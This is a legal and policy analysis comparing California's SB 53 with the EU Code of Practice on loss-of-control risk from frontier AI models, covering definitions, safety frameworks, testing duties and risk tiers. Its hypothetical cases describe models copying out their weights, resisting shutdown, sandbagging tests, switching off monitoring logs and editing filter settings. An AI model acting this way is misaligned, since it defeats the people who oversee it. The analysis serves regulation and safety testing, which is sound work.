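SB 53's whistleblower chapter, in California's Labor Code, has its own slightly wider definitions. They refer to foundation models, so they cover a frontier developer's smaller models as well as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Property damage alone is enough for an incident involving model weights to qualify, but a loss-of-control incident still requires death or bodily injury.

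This wider wording affects only which employees the whistleblower chapter protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a "critical safety incident". These employees may disclose either a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. An employee who works on preventing weight theft can therefore have protection even if the only likely damage is financial, but any danger the employee reports must still result from a catastrophic risk.

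### Loss of control in the Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) uses loss of control for the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition is in Appendix 1.4 of the Safety and Security chapter, alongside the other three specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

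Losing any one of the three abilities counts as loss of control. A developer might be able to switch off a model but not modify it, for example because the model behaves well during retraining and returns to its old behaviour afterwards. The definition also includes the word "reliably", so it covers a model that ignores one shutdown command in ten, even though people usually succeed in shutting it down. It doesn't require the model to evade anyone, so an off switch that fails because of bad wiring fits this definition more easily than SB 53's.

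After the definition, the Code lists things from which the risk may emerge. Some are tendencies, such as misalignment (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what people intend or value), resistance to changes in its goals, and power-seeking. Others are abilities or activities, such as self-replication, self-improvement, deception, reasoning about itself, and creating or improving other AI systems without human direction. The word "may" means that a signatory can't rule out loss of control just because its model shows none of these.

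Appendix 1.3 has a longer list of possible sources for all systemic risks, divided into three groups:

| Group | Meaning | Examples relevant to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What a model can do | Operate autonomously, evade human oversight, replicate itself, automate AI research |
| Propensities | What a model tends to do | Resist changes to its goals, seek power, collude with other models |
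| Affordances and context | What a model's surroundings allow | Access to tools and computing power, little human oversight, poor infrastructure security |

The three groups are useful because a loss of control often needs something from each. A model that can copy itself is less dangerous if it has no tendency to do so and no network connection. If the developer connects it to the internet, the risk goes up, but an assessment that only tested capabilities would miss the increase because the model's capabilities stay the same.

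The Code also covers a broader range of deception than SB 53. It defines deception as any model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including deliberately doing badly when the model detects that it is being tested. The deceived party can be anyone, and the deception need not increase catastrophic risk. The Code defines self-exfiltration separately, and that definition covers a model accessing its weights in secure storage as well as transferring them.

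Neither the definition of loss of control nor these lists set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. They don't cover every case of a chatbot failing to follow instructions, because the risk must also meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers.

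These tests narrow the definition without setting a minimum number of victims, such as 51 people. A coding assistant that ignores one instruction has a trivial effect, but if thousands of companies use a model that none of them can reliably stop, the effect could be systemic even before anyone dies. In cases of doubt, signatories are supposed to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of Article 3(65) and the probability and severity of harm.

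A court can apply SB 53's fixed threshold after an accident by counting casualties. The threshold is much less precise when a company uses it to assess a future risk, because no developer can predict whether an escape would kill 45 people or 55. The Code's wording is vaguer, but it directs attention to things a developer can test before release, such as whether a model shuts down when commanded. Its disadvantage is that signatories have more freedom to decide how much loss of control is serious.

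### From the AI Act to the final Code

The idea of loss of control comes from Recital 110 of the AI Act; Article 3(65) doesn't mention it. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and helps people interpret it, but doesn't create duties by itself. Recital 110 discusses risks that international approaches have identified, including unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Samwald and colleagues cite both the recital and those international approaches as grounds for their list of specified risks.

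The Code's first draft, from November 2024, described loss of control more briefly, as an inability to control powerful autonomous models, and listed the automation of AI research as a separate systemic risk. In the final text, one possible source of loss of control is a model that autonomously creates or improves AI systems. This change makes sense because part of the danger of automated AI research is that people would no longer understand or direct what it produced. It also means that a signatory that sees no connection between automated research and loss of control has no separate duty to assess that research as a specified risk.

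### How the Code treats irreversible harm

The Code has a provision on irreversibility and SB 53 doesn't. Appendix 1.2 divides the characteristics of systemic risks into essential and contributing ones. The essential characteristics repeat the tests in Article 3(65). The six contributing characteristics are that a risk:

- increases with a model's capabilities
- increases with its reach
- can materialise quickly, potentially faster than mitigations can work ("high velocity")
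- can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions
- is "difficult or impossible to reverse"
- can arise from a few actors or events and have a disproportionate impact

A harm is difficult to reverse if it causes persistent changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair, and impossible to reverse if the changes are permanent. These definitions cover both human extinction and a poisoned water supply that takes twenty years to clean up.

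Loss of control can have all six characteristics. For example, a capable model with many users might find a way to copy itself to outside machines. It could do so within minutes, and one copy could be enough to start the process. The copies could then launch cyberattacks, and the developer might never find them all.

But these characteristics have only a limited role in the Code. A signatory lists the risks its model might pose, analyses their nature and sources, and then decides which are systemic. Irreversibility is one of the things it considers in that analysis. Loss of control is one of four specified risks that signatories must always identify as systemic, so irreversibility matters most for other risks, such as a new kind of damage to the environment.

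The Code also doesn't set a stricter standard for accepting a risk when the harm would be irreversible. Signatories write their own acceptance criteria and must include a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the quality of the assessment and the effectiveness of the safeguards, but it doesn't have to be larger for irreversible harm.

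A signatory could reasonably argue that an appropriate margin for irreversible harm is large. Signatories also have to estimate the severity of harm, and permanent harm is more severe than temporary harm of the same size. The AI Office could make this argument to a company that ignored the difference. The company could reply that the Code mentions irreversibility under risk identification but not in the rules on risk acceptance, where the drafters could have put a special standard if they had wanted one.

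SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not distinguish between temporary and permanent harm. A serious injury that heals in six months counts the same as a death, and $2 billion of damage counts the same whether or not the owners ever rebuild. Even a permanent loss of control over a model qualifies only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of enough casualties or damage. A large frontier developer could treat irreversible risks more strictly in its frontier AI framework, but the definition does not require it to.

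### Four hard cases

The differences are easiest to see by applying both texts to the same hypothetical events:

| Case | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? | Loss of control under the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself out but hurts nobody | Possibly, if serious harm is foreseeable | No, unless the deception category applies | Yes |
| A model resists shutdown and 60 people suffer injuries | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable and more than 50 of the injuries are serious | Yes, even if all the injuries are minor | Yes, even without the injuries |
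| Control erodes over years without a single incident | No | Probably not | Arguable |
| A model escapes its user's control but not its developer's | Possibly, if serious harm is foreseeable | Possibly, if someone dies or suffers an injury | Arguable |

In the first case, the model has exfiltrated itself and evaded its developer's control, but SB 53 counts exfiltration of weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the model deceived its developer to get out, that could be a separate incident, but only if the developer concluded that the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the Code, this case is loss of control because people can no longer reliably shut down every copy. The Code also lists self-exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach that signatories must report, whether or not anyone is hurt.

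SB 53's definition fits irreversible harm worst when a model escapes. The escape may be the last event the developer could have prevented. Until someone was injured, the law would still treat it as a possible cause of harm, and possibly not as a reportable incident at all.

Suppose next that a model running a chemical works ignores an order to shut down, and a leak injures 60 people. If 55 of the injuries are serious, the harm exceeds SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. If only 40 are serious, it doesn't, but the developer must still report a loss-of-control incident because people suffered bodily injury. The developer must also report it even if a court accepts that the leak was unforeseeable, since foreseeability matters only for catastrophic risk, not for the loss-of-control category. Under the Code, the refusal to shut down would count as loss of control even without the leak.

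Gradual erosion of control is harder to fit under either text's definition. The hospitals that have depended on one hosted model for ten years can no longer work without it, but their dependence doesn't meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, both because there is no single incident and because the model hasn't evaded anyone. If the developer switched off the model and 200 patients died that night, there would be a single incident but still no evasion. A lawyer might argue that the deaths came from a "loss of control" and were therefore reportable, but the argument would be weak because the developer had full control of the switch.

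The Code's definition doesn't depend on an incident. If shutting down a model would kill patients, one could say that people have lost the ability to reliably shut it down, or that they still have the ability but also have a strong reason not to use it. The sources listed in Appendix 1.4 support the second reading, since nearly all of them concern what a model does and none concerns people's dependence on it. The signatory might still have to consider the problem under another heading, because Appendix 1.1 includes risks to critical sectors and to society as a whole.

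In the last case, SB 53 is clearer than the Code. A logistics company's agent might ignore the company's staff and keep rerouting lorries full of dangerous chemicals while the developer can still cut off access. SB 53 refers to the control of the "developer or user", so evading the staff's control is enough for that part of the definition. If a serious accident is foreseeable, the agent poses a catastrophic risk. But deceiving the staff wouldn't fall under the deception category, which covers only the developer's controls.

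The Code refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. If it means people in general, they haven't lost control, since someone at the developer can still stop the agent, but if it means the people who are supposed to be directing the agent at the time, they have lost control. The second reading seems better when the developer doesn't know that anything is wrong, because its ability to stop the agent then does little to protect people.

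## What must a developer do under SB 53 before release?

Before a large frontier developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to have a public frontier AI framework and to follow it. By the time it releases the model, it must also have published a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a shorter report. These duties, in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, mostly require companies to disclose what they do and keep their own promises. Each company chooses its own safety measures, and the section does not stop it from releasing a model it knows to be dangerous.

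### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write, implement and comply with a framework, and publish it on its website. AGORA's copy of the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". One framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, so the developer doesn't need a new one for each release.

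A company needs a framework as soon as it becomes a large frontier developer, even if it has no release planned. But the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company that first earns more than $500 million in 2026 doesn't need a framework until 1 January 2027. It could release a frontier model in December 2026 with only the short report.

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Five of them bear most directly on release:

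| Subject | What the framework must describe | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk | Which capabilities to measure, with which tests, and how high to set the thresholds |
| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in light of those assessments | Which safeguards to use and how strong to make them |
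| Review before deployment | How it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when it decides whether to deploy | Who decides, what counts as adequate, and whether a bad result stops the release |
| Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards | Whom to invite, if anyone, and how much access to give them |
| Governance | How it makes sure that staff carry out these processes | Who is responsible, and to whom they answer |

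The other five are the use of recognised standards and best practices, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and risks from internal use.

For loss of control, a company might set a threshold at the point where a model can copy itself to an outside server. It would test each new model for this ability and add safeguards, such as software that cuts off network access, to any model that had it. A committee would review the test results and safeguards before approving the release.

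SB 53 requires a developer to describe its review, but doesn't require that the reviewers have the power to delay a release. One company could therefore have a much weaker review than another, with a committee that can only give advice and meets after the company has announced the release date.

### How a company's promises become legal duties

SB 53 contains almost no safety standards of its own. It lists subjects that developers must address, and requires them to write their own rules on those subjects, publish the rules and follow them.

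SB 53 makes the commitments in a company's framework legally binding, and a company that breaks them risks a fine, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies from the research organisation METR. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy mainly risked criticism.

However, how easily this duty can be enforced depends on how specific the company's promises are. "We will test every new model for self-replication before release" is easy to enforce because the company either ran the test or didn't, while "We will conduct appropriate evaluations" is much harder because the company can argue that almost anything it did was appropriate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore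 advise a company to promise less or use vaguer language.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may reduce this problem. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares the two states, points out that the Act requires companies to describe "in detail" how they will evaluate models for catastrophic risk from misuse or loss of control. SB 53 has no such phrase. A company that operates in both states might write one detailed framework for both, and California could then enforce the details. How much detail California itself should expect is still an open question, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53.

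Companies can also change their promises. They must review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material modification, publish the new version with a justification. The statute doesn't define "material modification", and no official can reject a weak justification. ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, even at the expense of public safety.

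The 30 days allowed for publishing a changed framework also make it unclear which promises bind a company that has just changed its own. Suppose a company drops a safeguard from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without it on 5 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The company could argue that it complied with the framework it had adopted by 5 March. The Attorney General could reply that the binding framework was the one on the company's website that day, because the statute requires a company to publish the same document that it must comply with. The text doesn't settle the question, but the Attorney General's reading fits the law's purpose better, since otherwise nobody outside the company could know which promises applied on the day of release.

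Companies have often weakened their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere, although the companies also added 173 new commitments. Developers gave some account of the changes for eight of the revisions, but these accounts left out 30% of the material changes and described another 34% only in general terms. They were also more likely to leave out a weakened commitment than a strengthened one.

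SB 53's justification rule doesn't fix this, because a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing every change. Zhu suggests requiring companies to list each changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. The percentages are somewhat uncertain, since Zhu used language models to help classify the changes and no one else checked the results. Half of the revisions also date from before SB 53 took effect. Even so, readers who want to know whether a company has dropped a safeguard may have to compare the two versions themselves.

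### Does a framework need a threshold for loss of control?

It is unclear whether a framework would satisfy SB 53 if it had detailed thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks but none for loss of control.

The best argument that it would comes from the wording. The framework must describe how the company approaches defining and assessing the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". If the company uses no threshold for loss of control, an accurate description won't contain one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill in much the same way shortly before it passed. According to its analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests a company may answer no. ARI goes further and argues that a company could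 lawfully write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it doesn't consider them important.

However, the statute defines a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a model evading control is one of the three ways such a risk can arise. A framework with no protocol for evading control is therefore arguably incomplete. A document with no protocols at all is arguably not a framework, so a company that publishes one might be penalized for failing to publish a "compliant document". The list of ten subjects also mentions models that circumvent oversight, but only in connection with internal use.

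Some commentary supports this stricter reading. Kodama and Chen write that SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage the risk of AI systems evading control, although their guide is a summary and doesn't argue the point. The Assembly committee's analysis can be used to support either reading. A later passage describes the framework as explaining the company's capability thresholds and whether the risks arise from "misuse or model evasion". California courts sometimes use such analyses as evidence of what legislators intended, but this one is ambiguous.

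The company might also argue that its models are too weak to escape, so there is no foreseeable and material risk to manage. But it can't assume this without testing them, because the purpose of a threshold under SB 53 is to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The legislature's statements of purpose don't resolve the dispute. The instruction to interpret the act liberally supports requiring companies to cover every kind of catastrophic risk, as does a finding that calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But in another finding, the legislature says that it intends to create more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. This suggests that the legislature required disclosure but only hoped that developers would take due care.

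A framework that ignored loss of control completely would be hard to defend under SB 53, because it wouldn't describe the company's approach to one of the three kinds of catastrophic risk. A framework that discussed loss of control but openly stated that the company had no threshold for it would probably be lawful, even if the company's reason for not having one was poor. The law firm Steptoe seems to take a similar view of the law in general, writing in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that companies that depart from recognised standards and best practices have to report publicly how they fall short. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require companies to list shortcomings, but a company that describes its approach honestly will often reveal them.

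### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an existing one, "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outside experts mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A company can therefore send a model to outside testers without a report, but must publish one by the time it gives paying customers early access.

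Every frontier developer's report must include:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports, such as text or images
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can put these summaries in a system card or model card, which many AI companies already publish with new models.

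The report affects what happens before release, because a company can't summarise the results of a test it hasn't run. If its framework calls for a test before deployment, the company has to finish the test by then. Employees who think a model is unsafe can also point out that the results will soon be public.

But the company only has to summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework. The report needn't mention self-replication if the framework doesn't call for a test of it. If no outside evaluators took part, the company need only state that in the report.

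The company also has some control over when it owes a new report. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified" and instead requires the company's framework to describe how it decides that a model has changed enough to need one. Suppose a company gives a chatbot it has already released the ability to run programs and use the internet. This could greatly increase the risk of losing control, but if the company defines substantial modification only by the amount of additional training, it might conclude that it owes no new report.

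The phrase "concurrently with" matters most for open weights, which a company can't recall once people have downloaded them. A company can publish a model's weights and its report at the same moment. If the report shows that the model can evade monitoring, people may have downloaded the weights before anyone reads that finding.

### False statements and redactions

Because SB 53 relies heavily on what companies write about themselves, it also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The prohibition can apply to blog posts and interviews as well as official documents.

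There is an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A statement has to meet both conditions. Suppose a company announces that its model can't copy itself, and this turns out to be false:

- If the company had tested the model thoroughly and the tests had missed the ability, the exception probably applies.
- If it believed the claim but had never tested it, it acted in good faith but probably not reasonably.
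- If it had seen the model copy itself in a test, it did not act in good faith.

Legislators added this exception in September 2025, according to the Assembly committee. The statute doesn't specify who must prove good faith, although its whistleblower chapter sets out burdens of proof.

In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the statute, one commenter worried that the prohibition on false statements would encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another replied that companies can't stay silent, because they have to publish frameworks and risk assessments. Both seem right, since a company must cover the required subjects in its documents but can tell its executives not to discuss them on podcasts. A third commenter thought that the exception would make violations hard to prove in court. That may be true of predictions and opinions,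 but it's less of a problem when a company claims to have installed a safeguard that doesn't exist.

A company may redact its framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. For example, if a model escaped from a test environment, the company could omit the exact method so that nobody could copy it. It would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as it could without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years.

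The section doesn't require the company to give the state the unredacted version. The Attorney General could presumably demand it during a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. According to the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that it would be better not to require companies to disclose confidential information than to make them justify redactions. But without a justification, readers wouldn't know whether the company had removed a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

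### What SB 53 doesn't require before release

SB 53 lacks several rules that many safety laws have:

- It doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model. If tests show that a model could escape and kill thousands of people, its developer can still release it without breaching SB 53, as long as it keeps its own promises and reports honestly.
- It doesn't prescribe any tests. A company can check whether a model obeys shutdown commands ten thousand times, or never.
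- It doesn't set a standard of acceptable risk. One company may refuse to accept a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of catastrophe, and another may accept 1 in 100.
- It doesn't impose a waiting period between the report and the release.
- It doesn't require approval from the state, or even advance notice to it.
- It doesn't require an outside evaluation or audit.

ARI emphasises the first of these gaps, pointing out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, even after identifying it. This is true of the statute itself, but the company's framework may contain such a duty, and other laws may make the company liable for any resulting harm.

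Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, ARI contrasted SB 53 with the bill the state's legislature had passed, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Kodama and Chen, writing after the signing, describe the RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53 apart from its faster incident reporting and more detailed frameworks. So New York's final law isn't good evidence that other states have adopted a release standard.

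SB 53 does not require audits, which makes it harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside checks on compliance remain limited and that there are no standardised external audits. The state will therefore depend largely on whistleblowers, journalists and the companies themselves to discover violations. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, has predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

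Legislators left out these rules deliberately, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a release ban. Singer and colleagues also explain the argument for giving companies more freedom, which is that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise and the technology changes quickly, so rules written too early could entrench ineffective policies. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. Waiting for that evidence makes sense if early mistakes are small enough to learn from, but much less sense if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

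### An example: releasing a model without a promised safeguard

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can copy its own weights to an outside server. It also promises that if a model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts, it will not release the model without a monitor that automatically cuts off copying attempts. In March a new model succeeds in 35% of attempts. The monitor isn't ready, but the company releases the model without it on 1 April because a competitor is about to launch a similar product.

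On 1 April, the company broke its duty to comply with its own framework, even if the model never tries to copy itself outside the laboratory and nobody is harmed. The Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty, but SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to order the company to withdraw the model.

The company may also have broken a second duty, depending on its transparency report. If the company reports the 35% result and admits that the monitor is missing, its honesty doesn't excuse the broken promise. If it claims to have followed its framework, it has also made a false statement about its compliance. If its managers reasonably but wrongly believed that engineers had installed the monitor, the good-faith exception might protect that statement, but it wouldn't excuse the release, because the exception applies only to statements.

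The company could have avoided the violation by removing the promise from its framework and publishing the new version, with a justification, on 31 March. It could then have released the same model the next day. Removing the promise on 10 April would have been too late, because the company would already have broken it.

The answer also changes if the framework had promised less from the beginning:

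| What the framework promised | What the company publishes at release | Duty broken |
|---|---|---|
| The test and the monitor | The 35% result, and an admission that the monitor is missing | To comply with its framework |
| The test and the monitor | A claim that it followed its framework | To comply with its framework, and not to make false statements |
| Only the test | The 35% result | None |
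| Neither, though it discusses loss of control | Nothing about self-copying | Probably none |

The model is equally dangerous in all four cases. In the last one, the public might never learn about the 35% result, because the company didn't run the test under its framework and so doesn't have to summarise it. The company would still break the law if it announced that the model couldn't copy itself.

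A vague promise would be the hardest to judge. If the framework had committed the company to "appropriate safeguards" for models that can copy themselves, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that anything less than the monitor was inappropriate. The company could argue that its ordinary network security was enough.

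## What must a developer do under the EU Code before release?

A signatory to the Safety and Security chapter must assess a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, and judge them acceptable before placing the model on the EU market. It has promised not to proceed if it can't, a commitment that SB 53 doesn't contain. But the signatory decides for itself which risks are acceptable and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release.

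For companies that have signed the Code, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to it.

A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, and most of the Code's fixed deadlines depend on that date. The text by Samwald and colleagues requires at least one full assessment before then, in four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks from the model.
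2. Analyse each of them.
3. Determine whether they are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

The signatory needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

Suppose a signatory plans to release its first systemic-risk model in September 2027. The model is an agent that can write software and operate a computer for hours without supervision.

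### The Safety and Security Framework

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which covers all its models. For loss of control, the most important contents are:

- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, with a justification
- the safeguards that the company would need at each level of risk
- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached
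- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how
- who in the company is responsible for assessing and mitigating the risks

METR (2025) has published a template, based mainly on the Code, that companies can fill in. It has separate headings for the acceptance decision and for estimates of when higher levels will be reached.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to write a general document, but the Code's requirements for that document are stricter. A signatory must justify its criteria as well as describe them, and the document must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The AI Office gets unredacted access within five business days of the company's final approval, while California's agencies do not routinely receive an unredacted copy.

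The signatory must reassess its Safety and Security Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. The assessment must cover any instances in which the company didn't follow its own rules, and the reasons. The duty to notify the AI Office covers only the framework and its updates, not the assessment.

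### What specified status adds

Loss of control is a specified risk under Measure 2.1, so a signatory must treat it as systemic, and all the later steps apply. For most other risks, a signatory does its own analysis and might conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

| Step | Loss of control | A risk that isn't specified |
|---|---|---|
| Identify it as systemic | Always | Only if the signatory's analysis supports this |
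| Write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk | Always | Only if the signatory has identified it |
| Set acceptance criteria | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | Always | Only if the signatory uses tiers |

The Code requires signatories to have a threshold for loss of control, whereas SB 53 would probably allow a company to admit that it has none. This requirement was a change from company practice when the Code came out. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), no company's safety framework at the time comprehensively covered all four of the Code's specified risks, and Meta's left out loss of control.

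Measure 2.2 requires the signatory to write scenarios in which the risk might materialise. The signatory decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are appropriate. The company in the example might describe an agent that maintains software for an electricity supplier. When staff tell the agent to stop, it switches off the log that would show it is still running and continues to change the software that controls the grid.

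The company can use a scenario like this to decide what to test. If it had considered only a model copying itself to another server, it might never have checked whether the agent could tamper with a log.

### Testing the model

The signatory must also gather information that isn't specific to the model, for example from research papers, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. It must then test the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, as relevant to the risk (Measure 3.2).

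For loss of control, capabilities and propensities need different tests. To measure a capability, the company could instruct the agent to switch off a log without alerting a monitoring program, and count how often it succeeds. To measure a propensity, it could give the agent an ordinary task that would be easier with the log off, and see whether the agent switches it off without being told to. An agent that switches off the log only when instructed is less worrying than one that also does it unprompted, although a later version might start doing it unprompted.

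The Code also requires open-ended testing, meant to reveal behaviour that nobody predicted. Its example methods include red-teaming, in which testers attack the model or try to make it misbehave, and model organisms, which are models that researchers have given a dangerous trait so they can study it.

Appendix 3 sets standards for the tests in a full assessment. They must have:

- internal validity, so that the result is accurate for the test itself (a company that ran each task once would have trouble showing this)
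- external validity, so that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test
- reproducibility, so that other researchers can get the same result with the same data and methods

#### Models that underperform

A model may do worse in a test than it could because its testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, or because it recognised the test and deliberately did badly (sandbagging). The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both problems. Signatories can give the model more computing time and better tools, improve the instructions, or fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the kind of task in the test.

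Suppose the agent switches off the log unnoticed in 12% of attempts. With more time and better tools it succeeds in 24%, and after fine-tuning in 38%. A company that stopped at the first result would underestimate the agent's success rate by a factor of about three. A more skilled team of testers might get a rate even higher than 38%.

The testers must be at least as skilled as any malicious users in the scenario, and they must test the model under the conditions in which customers will use it. A loss-of-control scenario may have no malicious user, so the conditions of use matter more. If customers will let the agent use the internet, a test without internet access shows little.

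Developers must also test their safety measures and check whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated them. This is especially relevant to loss of control because the model itself may get around the safeguards. A filter that reliably blocks human attackers could still fail against an agent that can edit the filter's settings.

#### Time and access

Testers need enough access to the model to test it properly. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) and data on its internal workings. Testers also need computing power, engineers and time.

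Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks and test methods. This includes time to design the tests, fix errors and analyse the results, and a signatory can release the model the day after that work ends. The 20 days aren't an absolute minimum, but a signatory that gave its testers five days for loss of control would need a good explanation of why its case was unusual.

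#### Outside evaluators

A signatory must normally have qualified outside evaluators test the model as well. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and proper information security, and they must be independent of the signatory in their finances, operations and management. The Code doesn't specify how much income an evaluator may earn from one developer before it counts as financially dependent.

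A signatory can skip outside evaluators if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model, or if it can't find anyone qualified despite starting its search early and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The Code suggests searching through a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that can't find qualified evaluators must treat the missing tests as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the lack of outside evaluation in the Model Report.

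The exception for failed searches is reasonable, since few people have experience in testing for loss of control and a shortage of evaluators could block every release under a strict rule. But companies could easily abuse the exception if the AI Office never checked how hard they had looked. The Office seems interested in outside evaluations, which were among the topics of its first formal information requests in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

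Outside evaluators make the test results more trustworthy, but the company makes the release decision. If the evaluators conclude that the agent is too dangerous to release, the company can disagree, but it has to explain in the Model Report whether and how their input affected its decision.

### Estimating the risk

Test results alone don't establish how much risk a model poses. An agent that can evade monitoring in 38% of attempts may never try, or may do nothing harmful when it succeeds. Measure 3.3 therefore requires signatories to model how the harm could come about, and Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate its probability and severity.

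One simple way to do this is to divide the electricity scenario into steps and multiply their probabilities. The company might estimate that:

- there is a 5% chance per year that the agent, in use somewhere, tries to continue after an order to stop
- if it tries, there is a 38% chance that it evades the monitoring
- if it evades the monitoring, there is a 10% chance that it causes a serious blackout before anyone stops it

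The chance of a serious blackout is then 0.05 × 0.38 × 0.10 = 0.0019, or about 1 in 500 per year. If better monitoring reduced the 38% to 5%, that chance would fall to 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. The 5% in the original calculation is the weak point because it is little more than a guess. If the true figure were 50%, both results would be ten times higher.

AI Frontiers considers risk modelling and estimation a major advance, because companies typically just compared test results with capability thresholds and didn't estimate the risk itself. However, the Code doesn't require numerical estimates, so a signatory may write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". One company might use "unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another to mean 1 in 20,000. If the harm is irreversible, that difference could determine whether a release is reckless.

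### Tiers and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable systemic risk tiers for loss of control in terms of the model's capabilities. The tiers may also take account of propensities, risk estimates or other metrics. They must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

The company in the example could base its tiers on how often the agent evades monitoring:

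| Tier | Success rate in the tests | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Staff review a sample of the agent's actions |
| 2 | 50% | A second, independent monitor, and access only for vetted customers at first |
| 3 | 90% | No release until the company has developed better safeguards |

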